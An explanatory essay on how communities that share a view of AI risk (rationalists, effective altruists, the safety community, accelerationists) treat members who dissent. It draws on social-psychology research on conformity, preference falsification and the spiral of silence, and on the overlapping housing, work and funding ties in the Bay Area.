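# Social costs of dissent in communities that share a view of AI risk

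## The communities and what counts as dissent in them

People who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people who campaign against its regulation, often belong to communities whose members broadly agree on how dangerous it is. A member who publicly moves toward the other side may lose friends, their reputation, a grant or a job. A person's *risk view* is their overall judgment of how likely advanced AI is to cause catastrophe and what to do about it. *Dissent* means publicly stating, or acting on, a view that differs from the one most members of one's own community hold. A *social cost* is a loss that other people impose on someone for dissenting, whether in relationships, reputation, money or work.

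### Rationalists, effective altruists and the safety community

The rationalist community is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area and grew up around a few blogs, above all LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason clearly and correct for cognitive biases, and they took the possibility of machines smarter than people seriously long before most academics did. In the 1990s, as Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes*, Yudkowsky was on the Extropians mailing list and wanted humanity to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. Around 2001 he began looking for a way to make such an AI benevolent, but he never found one that satisfied him. By 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he founded, had concluded that further AI development leads to human extinction by default.

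Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and reason. It started among philosophers in Oxford and at first directed donations to people in extreme poverty. As its leading members gave more weight to future generations, they turned to existential risks, meaning events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI first among them. Money followed. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Justen puts its spending on AI risk since 2016 at more than $530 million. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had written a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, before he came to take the danger seriously. (Coefficient Giving also funds Justen's employer, a centre for AI journalism.)

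The safety community consists of the researchers, advocates and funders who work to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Many are rationalists or effective altruists, though many people in each group don't identify with the other. The community widened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and its concerns grew to include job losses and concentrated corporate power as well as extinction. Justen defines an AI "tribe" partly by belief and partly by camaraderie and shared infrastructure, such as annual events, funding sources and online forums. A dissenter risks losing access to that infrastructure.

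Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in these circles have come to share three expectations. They expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. They expect this loop to quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. They also expect superintelligence to transform the world very soon after it arrives. These expectations leave open whether the transformation will go well or badly. Yudkowsky's circle and Coefficient Giving's have both tended to think it will go badly, but they have quarrelled for years, sometimes impolitely, over how likely disaster is and how to prevent it.

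### Accelerationists and techno-optimists

The opposing camp, which holds that people should develop AI as fast as possible, is younger. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* is a sympathetic history of the movement. The founders argued from physics that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that AI is the next step in that direction. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, spread a more practical version. They and their allies fear that governments will use regulation to control people, that large companies will use talk of safety to shut out small competitors, and that delay will lead to lost lives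 and discoveries.

Supporters put "e/acc" in their online display names and called their opponents "decels", for decelerationists. But the founders repeatedly said that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and one, who wrote as Bayeslord, called such reliability engineering "valuable work". An accelerationist would therefore count as a dissenter for supporting a *pause*, a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI by one company or by all, but not for supporting technical safety research.

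Techno-optimists are a wider group who see technology as the main source of progress and most restraints on it as harmful. They include the "progress studies" movement, which grew out of a 2019 article by the economist Tyler Cowen and the businessman Patrick Collison, and the related "abundance" movement, whose supporters want to remove institutional obstacles to housing, clean energy and scientific research. Neither movement depends on a particular estimate of AI risk. Much of the safety community is techno-optimist about nearly everything except AI, and Justen remarks that the typical safety advocate loves riding in driverless taxis. The Extropians, among whom Yudkowsky started out, were also techno-optimists. Because the safety community and the techno-optimists share origins and work in the same industry, people can move from one group to the other, and others notice when they do.

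### What P(doom) measures

Members of the safety community often summarize their view of AI risk as a single number, P(doom), which is the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term began as LessWrong shorthand, probably in 2009, and became widely known in 2023. It works well enough for telling others where one stands, but it is a poor measurement because people apply it to different events.

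Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, gave several estimates in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same ten years at 46%. Any of the three could be taken as his P(doom). He added that his numbers changed from day to day and were precise to about half a significant figure. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complained that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss, but he thinks the chance of AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, is well worth debating. His P(doom) would be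 close to zero, which would leave out the risks he does take seriously.

Timing is a separate matter that the figure absorbs. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, the estimate for any fixed period is a product:

P(doom) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

Suppose one person thinks powerful AI is 90% likely to arrive within ten years and 20% likely to cause a catastrophe if it does. Another puts these chances at 30% and 60%. Both will report an 18% chance of catastrophe, although the first expects powerful AI soon and thinks they will probably survive it, while the second doubts it will arrive that soon but expects a catastrophe if it does.

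The estimate also depends on what people do in the meantime. Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, and about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. A low number can therefore reflect confidence in safety work rather than a belief that AI is harmless. Two people who both say 20% may also disagree about policy, with one wanting every company to stop developing advanced AI and the other wanting the most careful company to develop it first.

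### Four kinds of dissent

What counts as dissent depends on the community. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, according to Lambert. An accelerationist who gave that estimate would be dissenting, while people at MIRI would consider it optimistic.

The obvious way to dissent inside the safety community is to lower one's estimate of the risk. This doesn't require claiming that AI is a fraud or that progress has stalled. Williams describes "responsible" sceptics, among whom he broadly counts himself, who accept that capabilities are improving fast and that machines could in principle match any human ability. But they expect slower self-improvement, patchier superintelligence and more gradual social change. A safety researcher who adopted this position would still share the community's view of where AI is heading but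 not its urgency, and without that urgency would lose much of the case for treating AI as the first priority.

Members can also dissent by raising their estimates of the risk. Among accelerationists, any substantial estimate departs from the shared view. Yudkowsky made a similar move when he abandoned the Extropians' optimism. In the safety community, someone who started with a middling estimate may come to think catastrophe is close to certain, and colleagues' more moderate plans then begin to look useless to them.

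People can dissent without changing their estimate of the risk. In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, divided that community into people who want to "race to superintelligence safely", because they think somebody will build it anyway, and people who do not want anyone to race. He cited two public statements as evidence. In 2023 members of both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Tegmark offered a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence to the chief executives of all the American *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models, but none of them signed it.

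His division is too neat. One commenter on LessWrong wanted to attempt global coordination while investing in safety in case it failed, and thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. A longer reply, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, rejected the two-camp framing as counterproductive. But the disagreement over strategy is real, and people can lose their sense of belonging over it. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the essay there under the same title, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. The member concluded with dismay that those who would race had most of the movement's money and influence, and for that reason had largely stopped identifying as an effective altruist.

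A career move can also count as dissent, even if the person publishes nothing. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. Justen writes that many people in Yudkowsky's circle see Anthropic as one more company advancing a ruinous technology, and a hypocritical one. Many in Coefficient Giving's circle see it as the cautious developer that can do the necessary research at the frontier, set standards for its rivals and warn governments in time. A researcher who takes a job there therefore looks loyal to some friends and disloyal to others, especially if the job is *capabilities work*, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

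### Criticism and social cost

Any open group produces criticism, and groups that prize argument produce a lot of it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, MIRI's president Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), called Anthropic's communications "slimy". He argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on a duty to change the circumstances that seem to force the race. The criticism is harsh, but the company can answer it, and nobody loses a friend or a salary because of the essay alone.

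Shaming differs from criticism because it penalizes people for a position whether or not the arguments against it are any good. In the discussion under Tegmark's essay, one commenter held that people in the racing camp were not immoral merely for their position, but also wrote, "Sometimes you have to shame people." Another objected that encouraging factions on LessWrong uses up the trust that makes honest discussion possible there, and the objection has force. A rough test is whether colleagues who still disagree keep inviting the dissenter to dinner after their objections have failed to persuade. If the invitations stop, the dissenter has suffered a social cost and not just criticism.

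Outsiders can rarely tell whether a refused grant is a social cost of dissent. A funder who thinks a project rests on a mistake has a good reason to turn it down. The refusal is a social cost only if the funder would have backed equally promising work from someone with more agreeable opinions.

Fear of a penalty can also silence people whether or not anyone would impose one, so two conflicting accounts of the 2025 statement may both be accurate. Tegmark reported that an employee of a leading AI company would have signed it if he had not been worried about his career. An OpenAI employee replied that he disagreed with the statement but did not believe colleagues would suffer for signing it. As far as he knew, nobody there had faced pushback for signing an earlier petition in support of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

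### The factions in late 2026

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing ideologies rather than two opposing sides. The table below roughly summarizes the main ones. Its last column is inferred from what each group believes, not based on a survey.

| Faction | Usual risk view | What would count as dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety community, against racing | Very high risk; nobody should build superintelligence yet | Joining a frontier lab |
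| Safety community, for racing carefully | Serious risk; responsible developers should stay at the frontier | Demanding that those developers stop alone |
| Accelerationists and their political allies | Doom is a fantasy; regulation is the real threat | Backing binding limits or a pause |
| Wider techno-optimists | No agreed estimate; a presumption against restraints | Asking for broad restraints on technology |
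| Ethics and bias researchers | Present harms, such as discrimination, matter more than speculative ones | Putting extinction first |
| Responsible sceptics | Fast progress, slower and patchier transformation | Little to dissent from, as they have no organised community |

These groups now argue in front of a much larger audience. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears of extinction, and that calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier labs added to it. Meanwhile, the safety community was dividing more sharply over Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement against the company the day before its stock-market debut in November, and more than 1,000 people have signed it, according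 to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company remains true to its vision of building AI that puts safety and humans at the centre. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, does not fully take either side. He writes that the company looks admirable to people who think the problem is difficult but solvable with its methods, and inadequate to people who think it is much harder.

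On the other side, fewer people claim the e/acc label than at its peak in 2024, Justen observes, but the movement's hostility to regulation has passed into the "Tech Right", the faction around Andreessen and President Trump's technology adviser David Sacks. That faction competes for influence in the White House with populists such as Steve Bannon, who distrust the AI companies.

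## Why groups punish disagreement: theory and experiments

Much of the social psychology research on how groups treat members who disagree builds on a 1950 article by Leon Festinger, which gave two reasons why groups care about such disagreement. Levine and Marques (2016) summarize them in *Norm violators as threats and opportunities*. People rely on one another's agreement to confirm opinions that they cannot check against physical reality, and a group often needs agreement to reach its goals. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* gives the example that people can check whether an object is breakable by hitting it with a hammer. Nobody can test a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe that way, so people who hold such a forecast have little to confirm it except the agreement of others who share it.

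Festinger thought disagreement would lead group members to try to persuade each other, after which the dissenter might give in or the group might change its mind. If neither happened, the group could still restore agreement by no longer counting the dissenter as a member.

### Schachter's discussion clubs

In 1951 Stanley Schachter published an experiment on how groups treat a member who persistently disagrees. He set up discussion clubs on case studies, editorials, films and radio, and 8 to 10 people came to each club's first meeting. He made the case-study and film clubs cohesive by filling them with people who had said those subjects interested them, and filled the editorial and radio clubs with people who had no such interest. Each club then had 45 minutes to decide what should happen to Johnny Rocco, a juvenile delinquent guilty of a minor crime. The task was relevant to the case-study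 and editorial clubs but not to the film and radio clubs.

Three people in each room worked for Schachter. The "deviant" argued throughout for whatever most members opposed, which usually meant a long jail sentence when they favoured counselling. Another agreed with the majority from the start. The "slider" disagreed at first and gradually came to agree. Schachter measured how much the real members talked to each of the three in four successive periods. Afterwards the members nominated one another for committees and rated how much they wanted each person to stay in the club.

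Members were less keen to keep the deviant in the group than the other two, especially in the cohesive clubs. They nominated the deviant for the lowly correspondence committee more often than chance would predict, and for the prestigious executive committee less often. They treated the slider, who disagreed at first but later gave in, as well as the person who had agreed all along.

The results for how much members talked to each person were less clear. Members said very little to the person who agreed with them. They talked to the slider about as much as to the deviant at first, then less as the slider came to agree. Schachter had expected talk to the deviant to rise and then fall, because growing disagreement makes members feel more pressure to change the dissenter's mind but also less need for the dissenter, until they give up. This happened only in the case-study clubs, which were cohesive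 and had a relevant task. In most of the other clubs, talk to the deviant kept increasing. The radio clubs, whose members had little interest in the club and an irrelevant task, should have talked to the deviant least, but they talked to the deviant second most. Schachter's evidence that groups reject dissenters is therefore stronger than his explanation of how this happens.

According to the same chapter, later researchers found that what members say to a dissenter also changes. Members first try to convince the dissenter. As time runs short, they ask the dissenter to go along so that the group can finish. In the end they often act as if the dissenter were not in the room, so a dissenter may have more to fear once colleagues stop arguing than while they are still trying to persuade.

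Eric Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an open-science catalogue of replications, reproduces their conclusion. Members again voted against the deviant, though the effect was smaller than Schachter's. The committee result did not recur, but the pattern of talk leaned in the same direction as in 1951. The catalogue lists no other replication of the study. Schachter's clubs were also meeting for the first time, and their members had little at stake. An experiment on new clubs cannot show whether old friends would be slower to reject a dissenter or would take the disagreement more personally.

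Members may dislike disagreement even when it helps them. *Conformity and Deviance* also describes a 1987 study in which Wall, Galanes and Love asked 24 groups of four to seven students to choose and rank workshop topics for new students. The groups that argued constructively did the best work but were the least satisfied, while those with no conflict did the worst work and were the most satisfied. So a group could easily be glad that a dissenter left even if its decisions got worse.

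### Whether insiders fare worse than outsiders

In 1988, José Marques and colleagues reported that people judged a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who took the same position, and a conforming member more favourably than a conforming outsider. They called this the *black sheep effect*. The usual explanation is that members take part of their self-image from the group, so an insider's behaviour reflects on them in a way that an outsider's does not.

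In *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023) point out that many of the experiments behind the effect were tiny, including one that divided 37 people among four groups. Textbooks nonetheless often present the effect as robust. Bonetto and colleagues ran six larger studies in France and the United States, with 1,132 participants in all. Some Americans read a fake newspaper report of a fight between American and foreign basketball fans, then said how much they blamed the side that started it and how large a fine it deserved. French students judged a homophobic person who was either 21, like them, or 50. Across the six studies, people judged insiders and outsiders almost exactly alike, with a standardized difference of −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06).

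This does not disprove the black sheep effect. Bonetto and colleagues looked only at deviants, while the full effect includes the extra approval that conforming insiders receive. Sharing a nationality or an age group with a stranger in a short description is also a weak form of group membership. But in the two American studies that measured how strongly people identified with their country, strong identification did not produce the effect either.

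In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) make a closer comparison using a real defection. They asked Republicans who supported Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election how they felt about Democrats and about "Republicans for Harris", party members who backed his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris. Respondents were therefore rating outsiders and insiders who had made the same choice. On a scale from −100 to 100, they felt 3 points colder toward the Republican defectors than toward Democrats, a gap small enough to be chance. The defectors, rated about as badly as outsiders, had lost whatever goodwill party membership normally brings.

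Psychologists have also reported that people reject "moral rebels", who refuse on principle to take part in something others went along with. Later work attributed the rejection to those others imagining that the rebel would reproach them. The evidence for this related claim is weaker. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* lists two attempts to replicate the original finding, and both failed. On the whole, the evidence suggests that group members may treat a dissenter as coldly as they treat outsiders, but it does not establish that they treat the dissenter more coldly.

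### What a group gains from costly demands

A group that drives out a member loses whatever that person contributed, so the practice looks wasteful. The economist Laurence Iannaccone studied a similar puzzle in religion, where groups with strange rules and burdensome prohibitions often do well. *Sacrifice and stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) treats a religion as a club whose members benefit from one another's participation. A service is better for everyone there when the church is full and enthusiastic than when it is half-empty. But such a club attracts free riders, who enjoy others' enthusiasm and add little of their own, and enthusiasm is hard to measure. A burdensome rule drives free riders away if everyone can see who follows it, as with a rule about clothing.

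An invented example shows how members can gain from a rule that produces nothing. Suppose six members of a club of ten contribute 10 units of effort each, the other four contribute nothing, and everyone receives a benefit equal to the average contribution, which is 6. The club then bans some outside activity. Giving it up means a loss of 3 units for each committed member and 8 for each free rider, who has more going on outside the club. The free riders leave because a loss of 8 would exceed their benefit of 6. The average contribution among the remaining six rises to 10, so each has 7 after the loss of 3, one more than before. A loss of 5 would have left them worse off, so strictness helps members only up to a point. Those who stay also have fewer attractive things to do elsewhere, and they tend to put more of their time into the group.

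Iannaccone extended the model to communes, political parties, work groups and families. The model is about sacrifice, so applying it to opinions takes a further step. Professing a belief that outsiders find absurd can be a sacrifice because it invites ridicule. A member who publicly softens the belief escapes some of that ridicule while keeping the company of people who still endure it, and may look to them like a free rider even if the change of mind is sincere. Members who have given up outside friendships also have fewer people to turn to if the group rejects them, particularly where their colleagues, housemates and partners are the same people.

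Sociologists have questioned whether strictness explains the success of strict groups. Gerald Marwell called his 1996 comment on Iannaccone's work "We Still Don't Know if Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why".

### Hiding an opinion

Members who see what dissent costs may decide to keep theirs to themselves, or to profess the group's view. The economist Timur Kuran, in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, called the latter *preference falsification*: stating in public a view one does not hold in private, because of expected social rewards or penalties. One person's statement rarely changes what a large group does, so the choice depends mainly on how it feels to be honest and on how others will react. In simplified form, a person speaks honestly if

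E > p × L

Here E is the expressive benefit, meaning the satisfaction of saying what one thinks, p is the probability that others will punish the speaker, and L is the loss if they do. Suppose E is 3 units and L is 20. If p is 10%, the expected penalty is 2 and the person speaks, but if p is 20%, the expected penalty is 4 and the person conforms. The decision depends on the speaker's own estimate of p, which may be too high.

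Preference falsification also hides how common it is. Each person who pretends to agree makes the majority look larger and gives the next doubter more reason to pretend. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part in them. People who disliked their governments had not known how many of their neighbours felt the same.

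The expected penalty for dissent usually falls as more people speak up, because a group can shun one dissenter more easily than ten. Suppose the penalty is 10 units for the first person to speak and drops by 1 for each person who has already spoken. Someone who values honesty at 7.5 units will wait until three others have spoken, when the penalty is 7. In a 1978 article on riots and other collective behaviour, the sociologist Mark Granovetter called the number of others a person waits for their *threshold*, and he showed that one person's threshold can determine what a whole crowd does.

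Suppose ten members of a group all privately doubt its view, and each will speak only after a certain number of others have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one member at each, the member with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the member with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the lowest threshold is 1 instead of 0, nobody goes first and all ten stay silent, even though their private opinions are the same and their average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

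| Thresholds of the ten members | Number who speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

If the lowest threshold stays at 0 but the next one rises from 1 to 2, only one member speaks. An observer would probably take that person for a crank, even though everyone else in the room agrees. The group is much less fragile when two members are willing to go first. With the thresholds in the bottom row, if any one of the ten never spoke, the other nine still would.

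In real groups, unlike in the example, members don't all hear one another, and a respected elder's doubts may count for more than those of several newcomers. Even so, the example gives a reason to doubt that silence means agreement.

### How often people keep quiet

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly through the *spiral of silence*, a theory Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974. She argued that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their opinion then seems rarer than it is, which silences more of the people who hold it.

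*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), by Jörg Matthes and colleagues, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. People were more willing to express a political opinion when they thought others shared it, but the average correlation was only 0.10. If half of all people speak up overall, this corresponds to about 55% of those who feel supported and 45% of those who do not. The correlation was no weaker online than offline. It was largest, at 0.34 (about 67% against 33%), when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that directly affected their lives. People seem to be most careful about sharing opinions with those they would find hardest to replace.

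A correlation between perceived support and willingness to speak does not show which came first. Outspoken people might assume that others agree with them. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, noted that few studies had followed people over time, and used a survey that questioned the same people about unemployment three times. Changes in the support they perceived were correlated with changes in their willingness to speak, as the theory predicts.

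Some surveys find a wider gap than the average. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, collected 439 responses from members of twelve political communities on Reddit. They asked only about topics that members considered acceptable to discuss there, to exclude silence that merely followed the rules. Participants who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority. This implies that those who believed they were in the majority stayed silent roughly 44% of the time, so much of the silence must have ordinary causes, such as a lack of interest.

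Members were more willing to share a minority opinion in communities they considered diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more content. Zhao and colleagues had expected active moderation to encourage minority opinions by protecting people from personal attacks. They also compared the views of r/politics members with what was posted on that large forum. About 59% of active members described themselves as liberal, while 74% of the shared links leaned liberal. Silence may not explain the whole difference, but anyone who judged the members by what was posted would overestimate how liberal they are.

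People who keep quiet in person do not generally speak up on social media instead. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,801 American adults shortly after Edward Snowden leaked details of government surveillance. Of the 14% who were unwilling to discuss the story in person, only 0.3% were willing to post about it. People who thought most of their social media followers disagreed with them were also less willing to join a discussion with friends or co-workers.

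The average effect is small, so most people who feel outnumbered must behave much like everyone else. It could still matter a great deal if it silences the few who would otherwise have spoken first.

### Dissent that groups tolerate

Groups also tolerate a lot of disagreement. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that members build up "idiosyncrasy credits" by being useful and by conforming, and can later spend them on departures from the group's norms. A founder can therefore say things that would ruin a newcomer's standing. But groups do not always treat high-status dissenters so leniently, and Wahrman offered an explanation in his thesis. When a group strongly expects someone to conform, its members are reluctant to admit that the person has not. They excuse, misread or deny the behaviour for as long as they can. Once they have to acknowledge it, they punish that person more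 severely than they would someone they had expected to conform less.

Dissent can come from attachment to the group as well as from a lack of it. Dominic Packer's 2008 normative conflict model predicts that members who identify strongly with a group will challenge a norm if they think it is harming the group, while those who care less will tend to drift away. Levine and Marques describe a later study by Packer and others that supports the model. In that study, members who disagreed with their group's position were most likely to say so when they identified strongly with the group and believed the position threatened its future.

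Such dissenters will fare better if others can see their loyalty, but often they can't. Loustau and Young found that Trump's supporters felt warmer toward Republicans for Harris whom they considered loyal to the party, and warmer still toward those who seemed thoroughly Republican. But on a six-point scale, the defectors rated their own loyalty more than two points higher than Trump's supporters rated it. The findings about warmth are correlations, and people may also call someone loyal because they already like them.

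Small differences in wording can affect how a group responds to a dissenter. In one experiment that Levine and Marques summarize, newcomers proposed a new way of doing a task. Those who expected to stay were more persuasive when they used words such as "we" than when they set themselves apart from the group. In another, researchers described someone who had exposed a group's misconduct as either a "whistle-blower" or a "leaker". People judged the "whistle-blower" more leniently because they assumed better motives.

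The direction of the dissent also matters. Members sometimes welcome someone who holds a more extreme version of the group's position, because that sharpens the contrast with a rival group. If communities that share a view of AI risk do the same, a member of the safety community should face less punishment for raising an estimate of the danger than for lowering it, and an accelerationist should face less for dismissing the danger than for conceding part of it.

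Tolerance for dissenters can also disappear quickly. Six weeks before the 2024 election, Trump supporters who believed that Republicans for Harris were putting country before party felt warmer toward them than other Trump supporters did. One week before the election, those who held this belief felt colder toward them than other Trump supporters did. Two weeks after the election, the belief made no detectable difference.

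## Shared homes, jobs and relationships in the Bay Area

Someone whom Schachter's clubs rejected would still have had friends elsewhere, but a safety researcher in Berkeley may have few friends outside the community. The researcher's colleagues, housemates, closest friends and funders may be the same few people. When people have these *overlapping ties*, or several relationships with the same people, a dissenter could lose work, housing, friends and funding at once.

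### Houses, offices and partners

Group living is common in the Bay Area well beyond the people who worry about AI. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* attributes this to very high rents and to Victorian mansions with so many bedrooms that some now house 20 people. Rationalists and effective altruists often choose one another as housemates. In February 2023 TIME described a Victorian house in San Francisco where effective altruists lived with AI researchers, rationalists and start-up founders. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the house regularly hosted effective altruism events.

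Many also work in the same few buildings. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened a Berkeley office in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, and 500 to 600 people used it before it closed in March 2023. Constellation, a research centre in downtown Berkeley, now hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations. According to its job advertisement for a *Site Operations Lead*, dozens of people from its programmes have gone on to safety roles at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, smaller research groups and government institutes. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs a smaller office nearby for over 40 people. It describes the office, in an advertisement for a *Co-working Space Manager*, as a space for community and celebration as well as research. Someone who calls for a halt to the labs' work may therefore be criticising people who share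 their office. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, broke with friends at the labs.

Many of the community's gatherings take place at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone turned into a conference campus. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025) called it the rationalists' de facto headquarters. The blogger ZMD told Metz that the religious framing was inappropriate in a news article (*My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*). Lightcone rents the campus to all sorts of groups but charges less for projects it thinks are good for the world (Lightcone Infrastructure, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*). Nearly 500 people, including employees of organisations that build AI or try to contain it, attended the community's winter holiday, the Secular Solstice, in Berkeley in December 2025, according to a hostile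 essay by the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. At the darkest point of the ceremony, the organiser told them he did not think humanity would survive. This was probably awkward for anyone there who had privately come to think the danger was small.

Some members are polyamorous, meaning that they have several partners with everyone's knowledge. Nobody has good data on how many, but a former data scientist in the movement gave TIME an estimate of about 30%. Polyamory also indirectly connects each person to their partners' other partners, called *metamours*. Many people are happy with these arrangements, but several women told TIME that men who controlled career opportunities used them to draw younger women into relationships they did not want.

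Members also fund, advise and employ one another. The best-documented case is a grant of $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, recommended for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in ranking OpenAI among the two most suitable organisations of its kind, but did not say which ones. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, and Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in its first funding round. None of this shows that the grant was improper, but a serious disagreement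 between a few of these people could have put many relationships at risk.

### What changes when ties break together

Suppose someone's five most important relationships are with an employer, a housemate, a partner, a close friend and a funder, and each has a 10% chance of ending if the person dissents publicly. The average loss is half a relationship, whether the five people are strangers to one another who decide separately or members of one circle who all make the same decision. But the chance of losing all five relationships is 1 in 100,000 if they decide separately and 10% if they decide together.

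| Ties lost | Chance if the ties are separate | Chance if they break together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 90% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.045% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

If someone has five separate ties, each with a 10% chance of breaking, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. If the ties break together, it is 1 in 10. The person with separate ties is much more likely to lose somebody (41% against 10%), but will almost always have people left to turn to.

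The average loss is the same in both cases, but most people are risk-averse about losses like these, because each one hurts more when fewer friends remain to help. A simple way to represent this is to set the harm equal to the square of the number of ties lost, so that losing one tie does 1 unit of harm, losing two does 4 and losing all five does 25. The expected harm from dissent is then 0.7 units with separate ties and 2.5 units with ties that break together. If saying what they think is worth 1.5 units to each person, the one with separate ties speaks and the other keeps quiet, although both hold the same opinion.

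The worst outcome is worse for someone who depends on their job or home. An H-1B work visa ties a foreign worker to an employer, and a worker who loses that job usually has 60 days at most to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If this adds 10 units to the cost of losing the job, the expected cost rises by 1 unit in both cases, to 1.7 and 3.5, and now even the person with separate ties stays silent. The same applies to someone who rents a room from a colleague or has no savings.

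Real networks fall between the two cases. The Bay Area has several circles, and some members regard Lightcone and MIRI as quite separate from Constellation and Coefficient Giving, so someone unwelcome in one circle may be welcome in another. People who know someone in several ways may also be slower to drop them. In the example, if living and working together cut the chance of rejection from 10% to 5%, the expected loss without the visa problem would fall to 1.25 units, and the second person would then speak. Whether close ties silence people therefore depends on both how much they reduce the chance of rejection and how much they add to the harm it does.

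### Disagreeing about AI

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) is the clearest first-hand account of pressure over AI views. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. The closely connected Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning techniques. Most of Taylor's social life was in the community, and one of her most important friendships was with a housemate.

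Taylor writes that in 2017 the leaders of both organisations came to expect human-level AI soon, and MIRI became so secretive that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on. She doubted that such AI was near. Colleagues tried hard to change her mind and to persuade her that she endangered the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. One person in the community told her that to hold her opinion she must think herself a better reasoner than Yudkowsky, a way of arguing that she says Yudkowsky himself would reject. Others discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when AI would arrive, saying that a real discussion of the question among rationalists would make it arrive sooner.

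Taylor describes persuasion, secrecy and her own fear that people would call her crazy and push her to the margins, but she does not say that MIRI dismissed her or that friends left her over her forecasts. Her fear kept her from writing publicly for years. As Granovetter's thresholds would predict, she found it easier after Zoe Curzi, a former member of another Bay Area group, published a similar account and LessWrong readers received it well.

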